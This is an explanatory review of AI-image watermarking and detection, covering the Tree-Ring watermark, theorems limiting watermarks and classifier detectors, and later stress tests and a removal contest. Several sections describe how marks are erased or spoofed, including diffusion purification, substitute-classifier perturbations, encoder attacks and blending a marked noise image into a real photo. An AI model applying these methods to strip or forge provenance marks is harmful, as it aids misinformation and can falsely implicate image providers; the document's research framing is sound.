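# Image watermarking and AI-image detection at the University of Maryland: the Tree-Ring watermark and the limits of detectors

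## May 2023: Tree-Ring puts the watermark in the starting noise

Image watermarking hides a signal in a picture so that a detector can later tell where the picture came from. It is now also used to mark AI-generated images. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that marking AI output can help against misinformation and deception but is not a complete solution. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that such tools are still used inconsistently. Much of the debate goes back to two pieces of work from the University of Maryland in 2023. Tom Goldstein's group proposed a watermark called Tree-Ring. Soheil Feizi's group proved limits on watermarks and deepfake detectors and broke several of them, including Tree-Ring.

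There are other ways to identify an AI-made image. A post-hoc watermark changes the pixels slightly after the model has made the image. Signed metadata attaches a record of origin to the file. It can be lost in a screenshot, but it holds more detail than a watermark, as OpenAI notes in explaining why its images carry both. A classifier-based detector needs no mark and relies on features of the image itself. Critics cited in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* call this approach reactive and inaccurate.

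A diffusion model makes a picture from an array of random numbers called the initial noise. A neural network, guided by a text prompt, estimates which part of the array is noise, and the program removes some of it. After a few dozen rounds, a picture remains.

A watermark detector's evasion error is the share of watermarked images that it misses, and its spoofing error is the share of unwatermarked images that it accepts as watermarked. A stricter threshold lowers spoofing error and raises evasion error. AUROC, or AUC, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random watermarked image scores higher than a random unwatermarked one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) is the share of watermarked images that the detector catches when the share of unwatermarked images it wrongly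 flags is held at a set level, such as 1%.

### How the mark goes in and comes out

Yuxin Wen, John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein posted *Tree-Ring Watermarks* on 31 May 2023. They acknowledge support from TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI funded by the US National Science Foundation, and from military research offices, Capital One, Amazon and Open Philanthropy. The title of the NeurIPS proceedings version, *Tree-Rings Watermarks*, no longer includes the word "robust", but the abstract still describes the watermark as far more robust than the alternatives then in use.

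The paper describes its setting through two characters, Gene and Fiona. Gene owns a diffusion model and offers it through an API, so users can generate pictures without having the model itself. Fiona generates a picture, edits it to try to remove the watermark, then uses it in a forbidden way and claims it as her own. Gene must decide whether the edited picture came from his model without knowing the prompt or settings that produced it. Wen and colleagues call Fiona a forger, which is confusing now because later work reserves "forgery" for the opposite act of making an image that a genuine detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model.

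Most of the tests used Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model that works on a compressed version of the picture. It represents an image of 512 by 512 pixels as four channels of 64 by 64 numbers. Gene fills these channels at random from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, as any user of the model would, then computes the Fourier transform of one channel. The transform rewrites the grid as a sum of waves, with one complex number, or coefficient, for the strength and position of each wave. Broad waves sit at the centre of the transformed grid and fine ones towards the edge.

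Gene lays a circular mask over the centre and overwrites the coefficients inside it with a secret pattern, the key. A mask of radius 10, the setting in the main experiments, covers 317 of the channel's 4,096 coefficients. Everything outside the circle stays random. Gene then transforms the grid back and lets the model generate a picture as usual, with no retraining. Writing the key straight into the noise would be simpler but might leave a noticeable pattern in the picture. The grid that comes back contains imaginary numbers, which the network cannot take, so the software drops them. Ci, Yang and colleagues pointed out in *RingID* that the model therefore starts from a damaged copy of the key.

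To check a picture, Gene runs the model backwards, which is called inversion. This relies on DDIM, a way of running a diffusion model in which the same noise always gives the same picture. At each step t the network estimates the noise ε in the current array xₜ, and subtracting that noise gives a guess x̂₀ at the finished picture. Generation mixes this guess with slightly less noise than before. Inversion mixes it with slightly more:

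xₜ₊₁ = √aₜ₊₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − aₜ₊₁) · ε(xₜ)

Here a is a fixed schedule that falls from nearly 1 for a clean picture to nearly 0 for pure noise. The formula is approximate because it uses the noise estimate from step t to move to step t+1, which assumes that neighbouring steps are similar. Gene also has to leave the prompt empty, which adds error because Fiona's prompt shaped the original run. Wen and colleagues still found that the recovered noise was close enough to the true noise, and the whole scheme depends on this empirical finding.

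The last step is a comparison. Gene takes the Fourier transform of the recovered noise, reads off the n coefficients yᵢ under the mask, and computes their average absolute difference from the key, the L1 distance:

d = (1/n) · Σ |kᵢ − yᵢ|

If d falls below a threshold, Gene declares the picture watermarked.

### Three keys

The pattern inside the circle determines which edits the mark can survive, because of standard properties of the Fourier transform. Rotating a picture rotates its transform by the same angle. Shifting the picture multiplies each coefficient by a complex number of size one, which changes the wave's position but not its strength. Enlarging the picture squeezes the transform inwards. Adding a constant to every pixel of a channel changes only the coefficient at the centre. A good key should also look like Gaussian noise, because the model was trained to start from it and may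 produce worse pictures from anything else.

The Zeros key fills the circle with zeros. Rotating the image leaves the disc unchanged, and shifting the image only multiplies the values in the disc, so they stay zero. Cropping and enlarging shrink the disc but leave much of it in place. One drawback is that the zeros replace random values that the model is designed to start from. There is also only one possible Zeros key, so two companies using it could not tell their images apart.

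With Rand, Gene draws every coefficient independently from a Gaussian distribution. This disturbs the model least and in principle allows any number of keys, but rotating the image moves each value to the wrong place, so the key no longer matches.

Rings is the compromise that gave the method its name. Gene draws one Gaussian value for each of a set of concentric rings and repeats it around the ring. Rotation leaves the rings unchanged, different draws give different keys, and the values stay fairly close to ordinary noise. Rings protects less well against cropping, because enlarging the cropped picture pulls the rings inwards and out of line with the key.

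This reasoning applies to an array and its own transform. But Fiona edits the finished picture, and Gene looks for the pattern in noise recovered from that picture by running a neural network dozens of times. No theorem guarantees that rotating the picture rotates the recovered noise. Wen and colleagues report, with some surprise, that the invariances carry over in their tests.

### From a distance to a P-value

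A distance alone does not tell Gene how likely a false accusation is. The paper therefore converts it into a P-value, the probability that an unmarked image would match the key this well by chance. The null hypothesis is that an image without the mark, once inverted, gives coefficients yᵢ that are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance σ². This is plausible because adding noise step by step turns any picture into Gaussian noise in the end. Gene estimates σ² from the image itself, as the average of |yᵢ|² under the mask, and computes the score

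η = (1/σ²) · Σ |kᵢ − yᵢ|²

Squares replace the absolute differences because sums of squared Gaussians have a known distribution. If the null hypothesis holds, yᵢ/σ is a standard Gaussian centred on zero, and so (kᵢ − yᵢ)/σ is a standard Gaussian centred on kᵢ/σ. Add up the squares of n standard Gaussians centred on zero and the total follows the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. When the centres lie away from zero, the total follows the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which has one more parameter, the sum of the squared offsets: λ = (1/σ²) · Σ |kᵢ|². The P-value is the part of that distribution at or below the observed score:

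p = Pr(χ²(n, λ) ≤ η)

In the paper, n is the number of coefficients under the mask. *Forging Tree-Ring* (Tamim, Toufique and Islam, 2026), a student project that analyzed the detector's code, reports that the released software counts the real and imaginary parts separately, so radius 10 gives 634 degrees of freedom. If the key is roughly as strong as the noise around it, λ is also near 634, and an unmarked image should score about 1,268 with a standard deviation of about 62. A perfect match scores 0, far enough below that for extremely small probabilities.

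The paper gives the example of a picture made from the prompt "Anime art of a dog in Shenandoah National Park". Without a watermark, the P-value is 0.27. With the Rings key it is 3.73 × 10⁻⁶⁰, and after colour jitter with a brightness factor of 6 it is still 7.41 × 10⁻¹⁶. The watermark held up less well in a picture of an astronaut on a horse, where added noise raised the P-value from 9.91 × 10⁻⁵¹ to 2.90 × 10⁻⁵. A detector set to allow one false alarm in a hundred would still easily catch that picture, but one set to allow one in a million would miss it.

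P-values as small as 10⁻⁶⁰ deserve some suspicion. Their derivation assumes that the noise values recovered from an image are Gaussian and independent of one another. The evidence is a histogram of the noise recovered from a natural image, which does look Gaussian, but a histogram cannot show independence. The threshold that Tamim and colleagues adopted for Stable Diffusion XL, a later model, provides a small check. A 1% false-alarm rate corresponded to p = 0.0261, where an exact test would give 0.01. The P-values there were therefore conservative, but no experiment of feasible size could test the far tail of the distribution.

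*Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) reverses Tree-Ring's approach by holding the image fixed and treating the key as random. Each ring in a ring key repeats a single value, so the key contains only as many independent draws as it has rings, and the score becomes a weighted sum of noncentral chi-squared variables. The probability that a particular photograph would match a freshly drawn key therefore differs from Tree-Ring's P-value, and someone accused because of that photograph might well care more about this probability. With the Zeros key, the test fails outright because a marked image drives the estimate of σ² towards zero, which makes the P-value too large.

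### What the experiment measured

Wen and colleagues tested the three keys on Stable Diffusion 2 and on a smaller model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each run used 1,000 watermarked and 1,000 unwatermarked images, and the published figures are averages over five runs. They simulated Fiona's changes to the images with six distortions: rotation by 75 degrees, JPEG compression, random cropping with rescaling, blurring, added noise, and colour jitter.

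The group compared Tree-Ring with three post-hoc watermarks. DwtDct and DwtDctSvd are classical methods from a family that Stable Diffusion's own code used at the time, and RivaGAN hides its signal with a neural network. All three were designed to carry a string of bits, so the group scored them by how much of the string could be recovered. Tree-Ring is designed only to show that a mark is present, which is an easier task. The FID scores below measure image quality by comparing a batch of generated pictures with real photographs. Lower scores are better, and Stable Diffusion scored 25.29 without a watermark.

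| Stable Diffusion 2 | AUC, undistorted | AUC, rotation | AUC, cropping | AUC, noise | AUC, average | TPR at 1% FPR, average | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDct | 0.974 | 0.596 | 0.640 | 0.293 | 0.574 | 0.092 | 25.10 |
| DwtDctSvd | 1.000 | 0.431 | 0.511 | 0.706 | 0.702 | 0.262 | 25.01 |
| RivaGAN | 0.999 | 0.173 | 0.999 | 0.888 | 0.854 | 0.448 | 24.51 |
| Tree-Ring, Zeros | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.877 | 0.963 | 0.715 | 26.56 |
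| Tree-Ring, Rand | 1.000 | 0.486 | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.918 | 0.702 | 25.47 |
| Tree-Ring, Rings | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.975 | 0.694 | 25.93 |

The headline result for Rings is an average AUC of 0.975, but AUC also counts performance at thresholds nobody would use, such as those that flag half of all unwatermarked images. At a 1% false-positive rate, Rings detects 69.4% of watermarked images. Even that false-positive rate is high for a large platform, where it means wrongly flagging 10,000 of every million unwatermarked images.

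The paper labels these averages "adversarial", but they include the undistorted images as one of seven settings. Excluding those lowers the AUC for Rings only slightly, to 0.970. The catch rate falls more, to about 0.64, because Rings caught every undistorted image but missed more than a third of the distorted ones. Zeros and Rand have slightly higher catch rates than Rings, though the differences are within about one standard error. On the ImageNet model, the average catch rate for Rings was 0.603 with the undistorted images still counted.

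Rotation accounts for most of the lead over RivaGAN. On rotated images, RivaGAN has an AUC of 0.173, against 0.935 for Rings. Without rotation, RivaGAN averages 0.967 and Rings 0.981. Much of the case for Tree-Ring therefore depends on one rotation result, and *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) repeated that test and reported an AUC of 0.463 for Tree-Ring.

Rings raised FID, for which lower is better, from 25.29 to 25.93, a change the paper calls negligible. The increase is about five times the standard error of the watermarked score, so it is probably real, though small. On the ImageNet model, FID barely changed (17.68 with the watermark, 17.73 without). Watermarked images matched their prompts as well as unmarked ones did. Zeros raised FID more, to 26.56, as the theory predicts. FID is an imprecise measure of quality here, since RivaGAN's watermarked images scored better than the unmarked ones.

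Further tests covered generation settings that Gene does not know at detection time. The number of generation steps had little effect on detection. If anything, inversion with fewer steps worked slightly better, so detection can use less compute. The mark also survived when the guidance scale, which sets how strictly the model follows the prompt, rose to 18, beyond its usual range of 5 to 15. A larger circle made the mark stronger but the pictures worse, and the group considered a radius of 16 a reasonable balance.

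### Limits that the paper states

Tree-Ring depends on DDIM, which was probably still the most popular way to run a diffusion model in 2023. Wen and colleagues say that someone will have to adapt the watermark if DDIM falls out of favour. The accuracy of the inversion also limits detection, so better inversion would improve the watermark.

Only the model's owner can look for the mark, since inversion requires the model's parameters. Wen and colleagues see this as an advantage because Fiona cannot check whether her edits worked. Their argument is weaker for Stable Diffusion, the model they tested, because anyone can download it and only the key remains secret. Outsiders may not even need the right model, since Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) forged such watermarks using unrelated models. The drawback of owner-only detection is that a newspaper that wants to check a photograph has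 to ask the company that may have made it, through whatever service the company provides. Google instead opened a public checking platform for its own watermark, SynthID, in October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*.

The paper also leaves open how many keys a model's owner could use, and whether each API user could have one, which would let the owner trace a picture to a particular account. According to *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), Tree-Ring can tell only a small number of keys apart.

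The paper's most consequential restriction is its choice of attacker, Fiona, which appears in the problem statement rather than the list of limitations. She rotates, crops, compresses, blurs, adds noise and changes the brightness, all of which any photo editor can do. She never trains a network against the watermark or works on the compressed array that holds the key. The 2023 figures therefore measure how well the watermark survives ordinary handling. Feizi's group had tried something harsher by September of that year, and *A Crack in the Bark* (Lin and Juarez, 2025) later presented a removal attack designed specifically for Tree-Ring.

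## September 2023: proofs and attacks that limit watermarks and deepfake detectors

Fiona, the attacker in the Tree-Ring paper, has only a photo editor. In September 2023, Feizi's group considered attackers who can also run a diffusion model or train a neural network. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023) proves one limit on watermarks and another on classifier-based detectors, and describes attacks on seven watermarks. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

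### Noise that no later step can undo

Diffusion purification adds Gaussian noise to a finished image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Weili Nie and colleagues proposed it in 2022 as a defence against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a neural network. It also works against watermarks, because the noise hides faint signals of either kind and the diffusion model then produces a plausible image without them.

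If x is the original image, the noisy version is

√ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · noise

The number ᾱ, which appeared as a in Tree-Ring's inversion formula, sets how much of the image survives. At 0.5, picture and noise have equal weight. Theorem 1 states that after purification every possible detector satisfies

evasion error + spoofing error ≥ 1 − erf( √ᾱ · W / (2√(2(1 − ᾱ))) )

Here erf is the Gauss error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. W is the Wasserstein distance between marked and unmarked images, which is the smallest average distance between the pixel values of paired images, over all ways of pairing each marked image with an unmarked one.

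The error sum is 0 for a perfect detector and 1 for blind guessing. A coin toss, for example, misses half the marked images and wrongly flags half the unmarked ones.

The proof starts with one watermarked and one unwatermarked image. Adding random noise to each produces two overlapping distributions of noisy images, and an image in the overlap could have come from either original. The total variation distance measures how separable the two distributions are, and for Gaussian noise the error function (erf) gives its exact value. A detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most this distance.

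The proof then extends the result from one pair to all images, using the pairing that defines W. Because the erf curve flattens as distance grows, the average separability over all pairs cannot exceed the separability at the average distance. Finally, the denoiser's only input is the noisy image, so it cannot restore information that the noise destroyed, and the theorem holds for any denoising method. A better denoiser helps the attacker only by allowing stronger noise while keeping the image acceptable.

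At ᾱ = 0.5, the bound for W = 1 is 0.62, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate must miss about 61% of marked images. For W = 4 the bound drops to 0.05, and for W = 10 it is below one in a million. The bound therefore guarantees high detection error only when the marked and unmarked images are very close together.

The theorem also counts spoofing errors on unmarked images that have been purified, though few innocent photographs have been. A detector that recognized purification and flagged every purified image would do no better than random guessing by the theorem's measure, but it might still be useful in practice.

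### Faint watermarks fail and Tree-Ring holds

The group tested purification on 100 ImageNet pictures and their watermarked versions. Besides the three post-hoc watermarks from the Tree-Ring paper, the tests included WatermarkDM, MBRS and StegaStamp, which all use neural networks to hide their signals. In the table, t is the fraction of the diffusion model's noise schedule that the attack uses, so a higher t means more noise. The distance column gives the average pixel distance between a watermarked image and its original.

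| Watermark | Distance | AUROC, t = 0.1 | AUROC, t = 0.2 | AUROC, t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4.19 | 0.655 | 0.623 | 0.579 |
| DwtDctSvd | 5.54 | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.555 |
| DwtDct | 5.59 | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.539 |
| WatermarkDM | 7.26 | 0.876 | 0.644 | 0.568 |
| MBRS | – | 0.914 | 0.614 | 0.536 |
| StegaStamp | 17.40 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.781 |
| Tree-Ring | 117.58 | 0.996 | 0.976 | 0.928 |

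At t = 0.2, every faint watermark fell below 0.65, while Tree-Ring stayed at 0.976. With only 100 images, a score near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the differences among the faint watermarks mean little, but their gap from Tree-Ring is far too large to be due to chance.

The attack changes the images more than the paper suggests when it describes the changes as minimal. At t = 0.2, the typical pixel error for the faint watermarks was about 5% of the full brightness range, and SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images, was between 0.72 and 0.75. The group acknowledges that at t = 0.3 the attack may alter images too much for some uses.

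The attack also caused far more detection errors than the theorem guarantees. Taken at face value, RivaGAN's distance of 4.19 gives a guaranteed error sum of only about 0.04 at ᾱ = 0.5. That guarantee applies even to the best possible detector. RivaGAN's actual detector is presumably much worse at finding watermarks in purified images, and a better one might make fewer errors.

Saberi and colleagues call Tree-Ring a "high perturbation" watermark because of its large distance in the table. But Tree-Ring changes the starting noise, so a marked image is a different picture from its counterpart rather than a retouched copy. If two piles hold the same photographs in different orders, most pairs differ greatly when the piles are compared in order. W is still zero, because another pairing matches every photograph with its double. The distances in the table are only upper limits on W, as the paper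 acknowledges, so Tree-Ring's large distance does not prove that W is large.

The ranking also depends on where one measures the distance. In the compressed representation that a latent diffusion model uses, StegaStamp has a distance of 118.17 and Tree-Ring 52.81. Tree-Ring clearly resisted purification in the tests, but the theorem does not explain why. A plausible reason is that its key affects the picture's broad layout, which purification mostly preserves.

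### A substitute classifier breaks Tree-Ring

Xuandong Zhao and colleagues, who studied purification at the same time, argued that watermarks such as Tree-Ring and StegaStamp were more reliable alternatives. Feizi's group found another way to attack them. It trained an ordinary image classifier to detect Tree-Ring's mark, which people may not see, using 7,500 marked pictures and 7,500 unmarked ones. The classifier was right more than 99.8% of the time.

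The group then computed small pixel changes that reversed the classifier's output. The same changes also fooled the real Tree-Ring detector, although the attack had used neither the detector nor the key. The attack also worked on pictures made from a different set of captions. The changes looked much alike from one picture to the next, which suggests that the classifier had learned a trace common to all pictures with that key. An attack on one model is not guaranteed to work on another, however, and later stress tests found conditions in which this one fails.

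Changes of at most 2/255 per pixel, or two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale, lowered Tree-Ring's AUROC to 0.14, meaning that a random marked picture outscored a random unmarked one only 14% of the time. Erasing the marks would only have lowered the AUROC to about 0.5. It fell further because the group altered both kinds of picture, making marked ones look unmarked to the detector and unmarked ones look marked.

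The 0.14 score therefore combines evasion with spoofing. Someone who only wants to hide the origin of an AI image would alter marked pictures and leave unmarked ones alone. The score does not measure how many of the altered marked pictures would evade a detector with a fixed threshold.

StegaStamp was harder to break. Its AUROC was still 0.923 after changes of 8/255 and fell to chance only at 12/255, where the changes may be visible.

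Tree-Ring's owner can partly defend against the attack by purifying a suspect picture before looking for the mark. This can work because the mark survives purification fairly well and the attacker's changes are faint. At an attack strength of 4/255, purification raised the AUROC from 0.035 to 0.891, but the AUROC reached only 0.531 at 8/255 and 0.074 at 12/255. Blurring or compressing the picture instead hardly helped at any strength.

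### Real photographs that pass as AI-made

An attacker may also want a detector to attribute a real photograph to a company's model. Saberi and colleagues give the example of an obscene picture that damages the company's reputation. To produce such false matches, they blended a watermarked image of random noise into an unwatermarked photograph, and the detector found the company's watermark in the result. For Tree-Ring, they generated the noise image with the prompt "a noisy image".

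This attack requires a way to get a marked image from the system, but not knowledge of the key. It worsened detection for every watermark tested. RivaGAN resisted best, but some forged images passed as marked even when the detector was set to allow few false alarms. A company could refuse to mark images of pure noise, but the detector would still accept a mark made for one image when it appeared in another.

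### A limit on detectors that need no mark

Theorem 2 concerns what happens to a classifier-based detector when real and AI-made images differ only slightly and the detector must also tolerate disturbances.

The theorem treats the detector as two parts. The first turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and stays fixed. The second reads the features and gives a verdict. W is now the Wasserstein distance between the features of real and AI-made images. A detector is (σ, α)-robust if noise of size σ, added to the features, leaves its verdict unchanged with probability at least 1 − α. For Gaussian noise, let ψ = erf(W / (2√2 · σ)). Then

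AUROC ≤ (ψ − ψ²/2) / (1 − α) + (1 + 2α − 2α²) / (2(1 − α))

The proof reuses the idea of overlapping clouds. Noise makes the features of real and AI-made images overlap, which limits the AUROC on noisy features to 1/2 + ψ − ψ²/2. A robust detector gives nearly the same verdicts with and without the noise, so its AUROC on clean images cannot be much higher. The terms in α account for the small difference.

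With α = 1%, the cap is about 0.83 when W/σ = 1 and 0.97 when W/σ = 2. It reaches 1 when W/σ is about 2.6, so the theorem sets no limit at W/σ = 4. The trade-off matters only when the noise the detector must tolerate is comparable in size to the gap between real and AI-made images.

The group tested the trade-off on FaceForensics++, a collection of 1,000 videos with manipulated faces. Using frames made with two face-swapping tools, it froze the early layers of two standard networks and trained the later layers with varying amounts of noise in the features. It then measured how much noise each detector could withstand while keeping 99% of its classifications unchanged. Detectors that withstood more noise had lower AUROC.

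That agrees with the direction of the theorem but does not test the bound, because the experiment did not measure W. Also, the fakes were face swaps from a 2019 dataset, not pictures from diffusion models.

Theorem 2 limits detectors only under certain conditions, so it does not show that detection must fail. It applies to a given set of features, and a different first stage might separate real and AI-made images more widely. It also covers only detectors that meet the robustness requirement at every threshold, which is stricter than what a company with one fixed setting would need. A fragile detector can therefore avoid the bound, which leaves open how fragile a detector can be and still be useful on images from the internet.

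### How detectors do on the generators of 2025 and 2026

AI-made images have become harder for people to recognize. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that American adults identified about 71% of the images from early versions of the generator Midjourney. With generators from 2025 or later, their success rate was only 54%. Software can detect traces that people miss, and it does very well on familiar tests. The detector in *HEDGE* (2026) averaged 98.3% balanced accuracy, which weights real and AI-made images equally, on five standard benchmarks.

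Newer generators are harder to detect. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected images from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026 and tested 15 existing detectors on them as released. Most had an accuracy near 50%, the level of chance. Three missed at least 99.8% of the AI-made images. Changing the threshold would not have fixed this, because their scores barely separated AI-made images from real ones.

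Retraining on recent images helped a great deal. The best detector in the study, a small network the group designed, reached 88.5% after training on 12,660 images from the new collection. Much of what it learned did not carry over to images from other sources. On two other recent datasets, it scored 69.8% and 68.3%, and it flagged 26% and 47% of the real images as AI-generated.

In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a detector called PatchFor recognized 95% of the scientific figures made by a GPT model but only 12% of those made by Nano Banana, Google's image generator.

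Ordinary image processing also makes detectors less accurate. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) built a test using images from 42 generators. For the hardest part, they closely matched real and AI-made images in subject and quality, then applied a series of changes such as compression and blurring. The best existing specialized detector had an AUC of 0.550 on this part, and the best detector retrained on the group's own data had 0.752. One retrained detector scored 0.985 on easier, unprocessed images, so the low figures reflect a deliberately severe test. But people often compress and resize pictures, and processing also made detectors flag more real images as AI-made.

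A detector can also have a good AUC but a poor default threshold. For one generator, a detector with an AUC of about 0.92 caught only 35% of the AI-made images at that threshold.

The best counter-evidence is in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026). Its detector is a lightly adjusted version of DINOv3, a large vision model trained without labels, and averaged an AUC of 0.974 on 14 generators not used in its training. The near-chance results of older detectors therefore don't show the best that the approach can do, but they do show that a detector's published accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on generators released after it.

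Deliberate attacks remain a problem even for detectors that otherwise work. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested four detectors on pictures that GPT-4o made in 2025. The detectors had been trained on images from an old version of Stable Diffusion. Their AUCs ranged from 0.885 to 0.991, much better than the *AIGI-26* results would suggest. The real photographs were uncompressed and came from a separate collection, which may have made the task easier.

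The group then used other detectors as substitutes, much as Feizi's group had done with its classifier, and changed each pixel by at most 8/255. Under the strongest attack, the average AUC on the GPT-4o test fell from 0.940 to 0.015. The AUC of Hive, a commercial detector whose inner workings the group could not see, fell less, from 0.990 to 0.766, in a small test on other images. The attack mostly reduced Hive's accuracy on real photographs. Hive correctly passed 99% of them before the attack and only 52% afterwards.

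Mavali and colleagues also tried features from a model built to resist such changes. Under the same kind of attack, two detectors with these features kept AUCs of 0.690 and 0.757, while the original detectors' AUCs had fallen almost to zero. The detectors with the new features generally lost a modest amount of accuracy on unaltered images, as Theorem 2 suggests they would.

### What a robust watermark would need

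Saberi and colleagues call the design of a robust watermark "challenging, but not necessarily impossible", and name three properties it should have. The watermark must change the image enough to survive purification, a simple classifier must not be able to learn to recognize it, and noise taken from other watermarked images must not trigger the detector. In their tests, Tree-Ring had only the first of these properties.

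## 2024 to 2026: stress tests, forgeries and attempted repairs

In 2024 a larger test cast doubt even on Tree-Ring's resistance to purification. *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested Tree-Ring and two other watermarks against 26 attacks. The team, mostly from Maryland, included two of Tree-Ring's inventors, Wen and Goldstein.

The other two watermarks were StegaStamp, the post-hoc mark that Feizi's group had found hardest to break, and Stable Signature. For Stable Signature, the company retrains the decoder, the last part of the generator, to mark every picture it produces from the compressed array.

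The group used three datasets of 5,000 images each and ran most attacks at several strengths. It set the detector to flag one unmarked image in a thousand, a tenth of the false-alarm rate in the Tree-Ring paper. The table shows the share of marked images detected, averaged over the strengths, so 0.5 could mean good detection at the weakest setting and almost none at the strongest. "Regeneration" is a form of purification. The last column shows damage to the Tree-Ring images, on a scale where four in five attacked images fall between 0.1 and 0.9.

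| Attack in *WAVES* | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp | Damage (Tree-Ring) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.929 | 0.793 | 0.998 | 0.284 |
| Rotation | 0.375 | 0.594 | 0.357 | 0.648 |
| Cropping and rescaling | 0.332 | 0.995 | 0.540 | 0.463 |
| One diffusion regeneration | 0.612 | 0.001 | 0.943 | 0.323 |
| Four regenerations in a row | 0.443 | 0.000 | 0.909 | 0.466 |
| Attack through the model's own encoder | 0.448 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.253 |
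| Substitute classifier: marked and unmarked images from the model | 0.499 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.145 |
| Substitute classifier: marked images and real photographs | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| Substitute classifier: marked images from two users | 0.492 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.139 |

StegaStamp did best overall and Stable Signature worst, but each of the three had a different weakness. Regeneration removed Stable Signature's watermark because it replaces the special decoder with an ordinary one. The substitute classifier and the encoder attack could break only Tree-Ring, and they did less visible damage than rotation or regeneration.

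### Did regeneration really get worse?

Tree-Ring's detection rate of 0.61 after one regeneration seems to reverse earlier findings. Feizi's group had measured an AUROC of 0.976 after purification at t = 0.2, and Xuandong Zhao and colleagues had recommended Tree-Ring as a more reliable option. *WAVES* explicitly contradicts Zhao's conclusion.

Much of the disagreement may come from the metric. If the detector's scores for marked and unmarked images form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.976 means catching only about 38% of marked images at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. The AUROC of 0.928 that Feizi's group found at t = 0.3 means catching about 15%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but the 2023 result did not imply that Tree-Ring would pass the stricter test.

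The set-ups differed too. Feizi's group added noise to the image itself, while the regenerations in *WAVES* altered the compressed representation, where Tree-Ring also inserts its key. The *WAVES* group used an older diffusion model than the one that had made the pictures, to imitate an attacker without access to the company's system. It is hard to say how much each difference contributed, because neither test separates their effects.

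### The encoder is the weak point

Before inverting a picture, Tree-Ring's detector must pass it through an encoder, a network that compresses it into the array the diffusion model works on. If someone disturbs that array, inversion starts from the wrong values and the detector recovers a scrambled key.

The encoder attack exploits this. It makes pixel changes of at most 8/255, chosen to change the compressed version as much as possible. The attacker needs the encoder, but no key or marked training images. At the strongest setting, Tree-Ring's catch rate fell almost to zero. With other encoders the attack was much weaker, and average catch rates stayed between 0.888 and 0.953. The attack barely affected StegaStamp and Stable Signature because their detectors are trained separately.

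A company could therefore protect itself considerably by keeping its encoder private. Companies often trained their own diffusion model but used a public encoder, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3. *WAVES* advises against this.

The substitute-classifier results suggest a similar explanation. In the version that Saberi and colleagues used, the attacker trains the classifier on marked and unmarked images from the same model. This attack worked against Tree-Ring, but an attacker couldn't get unmarked images from a company that marks everything it releases. When the group replaced the unmarked images with real photographs, the attack failed completely. The classifier had probably learned to tell photographs from generated images, which is easier than finding the mark.

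The group also found a way to attack Tree-Ring without unmarked images. If a company gives each user a different key, an attacker can collect marked images from two accounts, made with the same prompts, and train a classifier to tell the accounts apart. Attacks using this classifier worked as well as the original attack. They did not reliably make one user's images pass for the other's, because the changes disturbed the whole compressed array, which destroyed the mark without writing a new one.

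For the same reason, the attack could remove Tree-Ring's mark but could not spoof it by adding it to clean images. The AUROC of 0.14 from 2023 combined both kinds of error, and only the removal half of that result held up in the new test.

Tracing a picture to a user is harder than detecting a watermark, because the detector must pick the right key out of many. The group simulated up to a million users and found that attacks did more harm as the number of users grew.

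### A contest to erase watermarks

These tests used attacks that the researchers had devised themselves. To see what outsiders could do, members of Goldstein's, Feizi's and Furong Huang's groups worked with researchers elsewhere to run a public contest, Erasing the Invisible, at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Teams received watermarked images and had to remove the marks while preserving the pictures.

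Erasing the Invisible had two tracks. In the black-box track, teams did not know which watermarking method the organisers had used. In the beige-box track, each image came with a label naming the method. The competition's *Getting Started* page describes a score that combined watermark removal with image quality. Human judges chose the winners, so that nobody could win by gaming the quality measures.

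The contest drew 298 teams and 2,722 submissions. Ding, An and colleagues report in *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* that the top five teams in both tracks removed the marks from at least 89% of images on average while keeping visual quality high. Keeping the method secret evidently gave little protection.

The 89% figure, however, describes only the best few of several hundred teams, and they had feedback that a real attacker might lack. During the contest, they could learn from the scoring system whether a change had worked. An attacker could get such feedback from a company that lets the public check images, but not from one that keeps its detector private. The figure is also an average over images, so it does not show how well Tree-Ring in particular held up.

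### Does Tree-Ring survive rotation?

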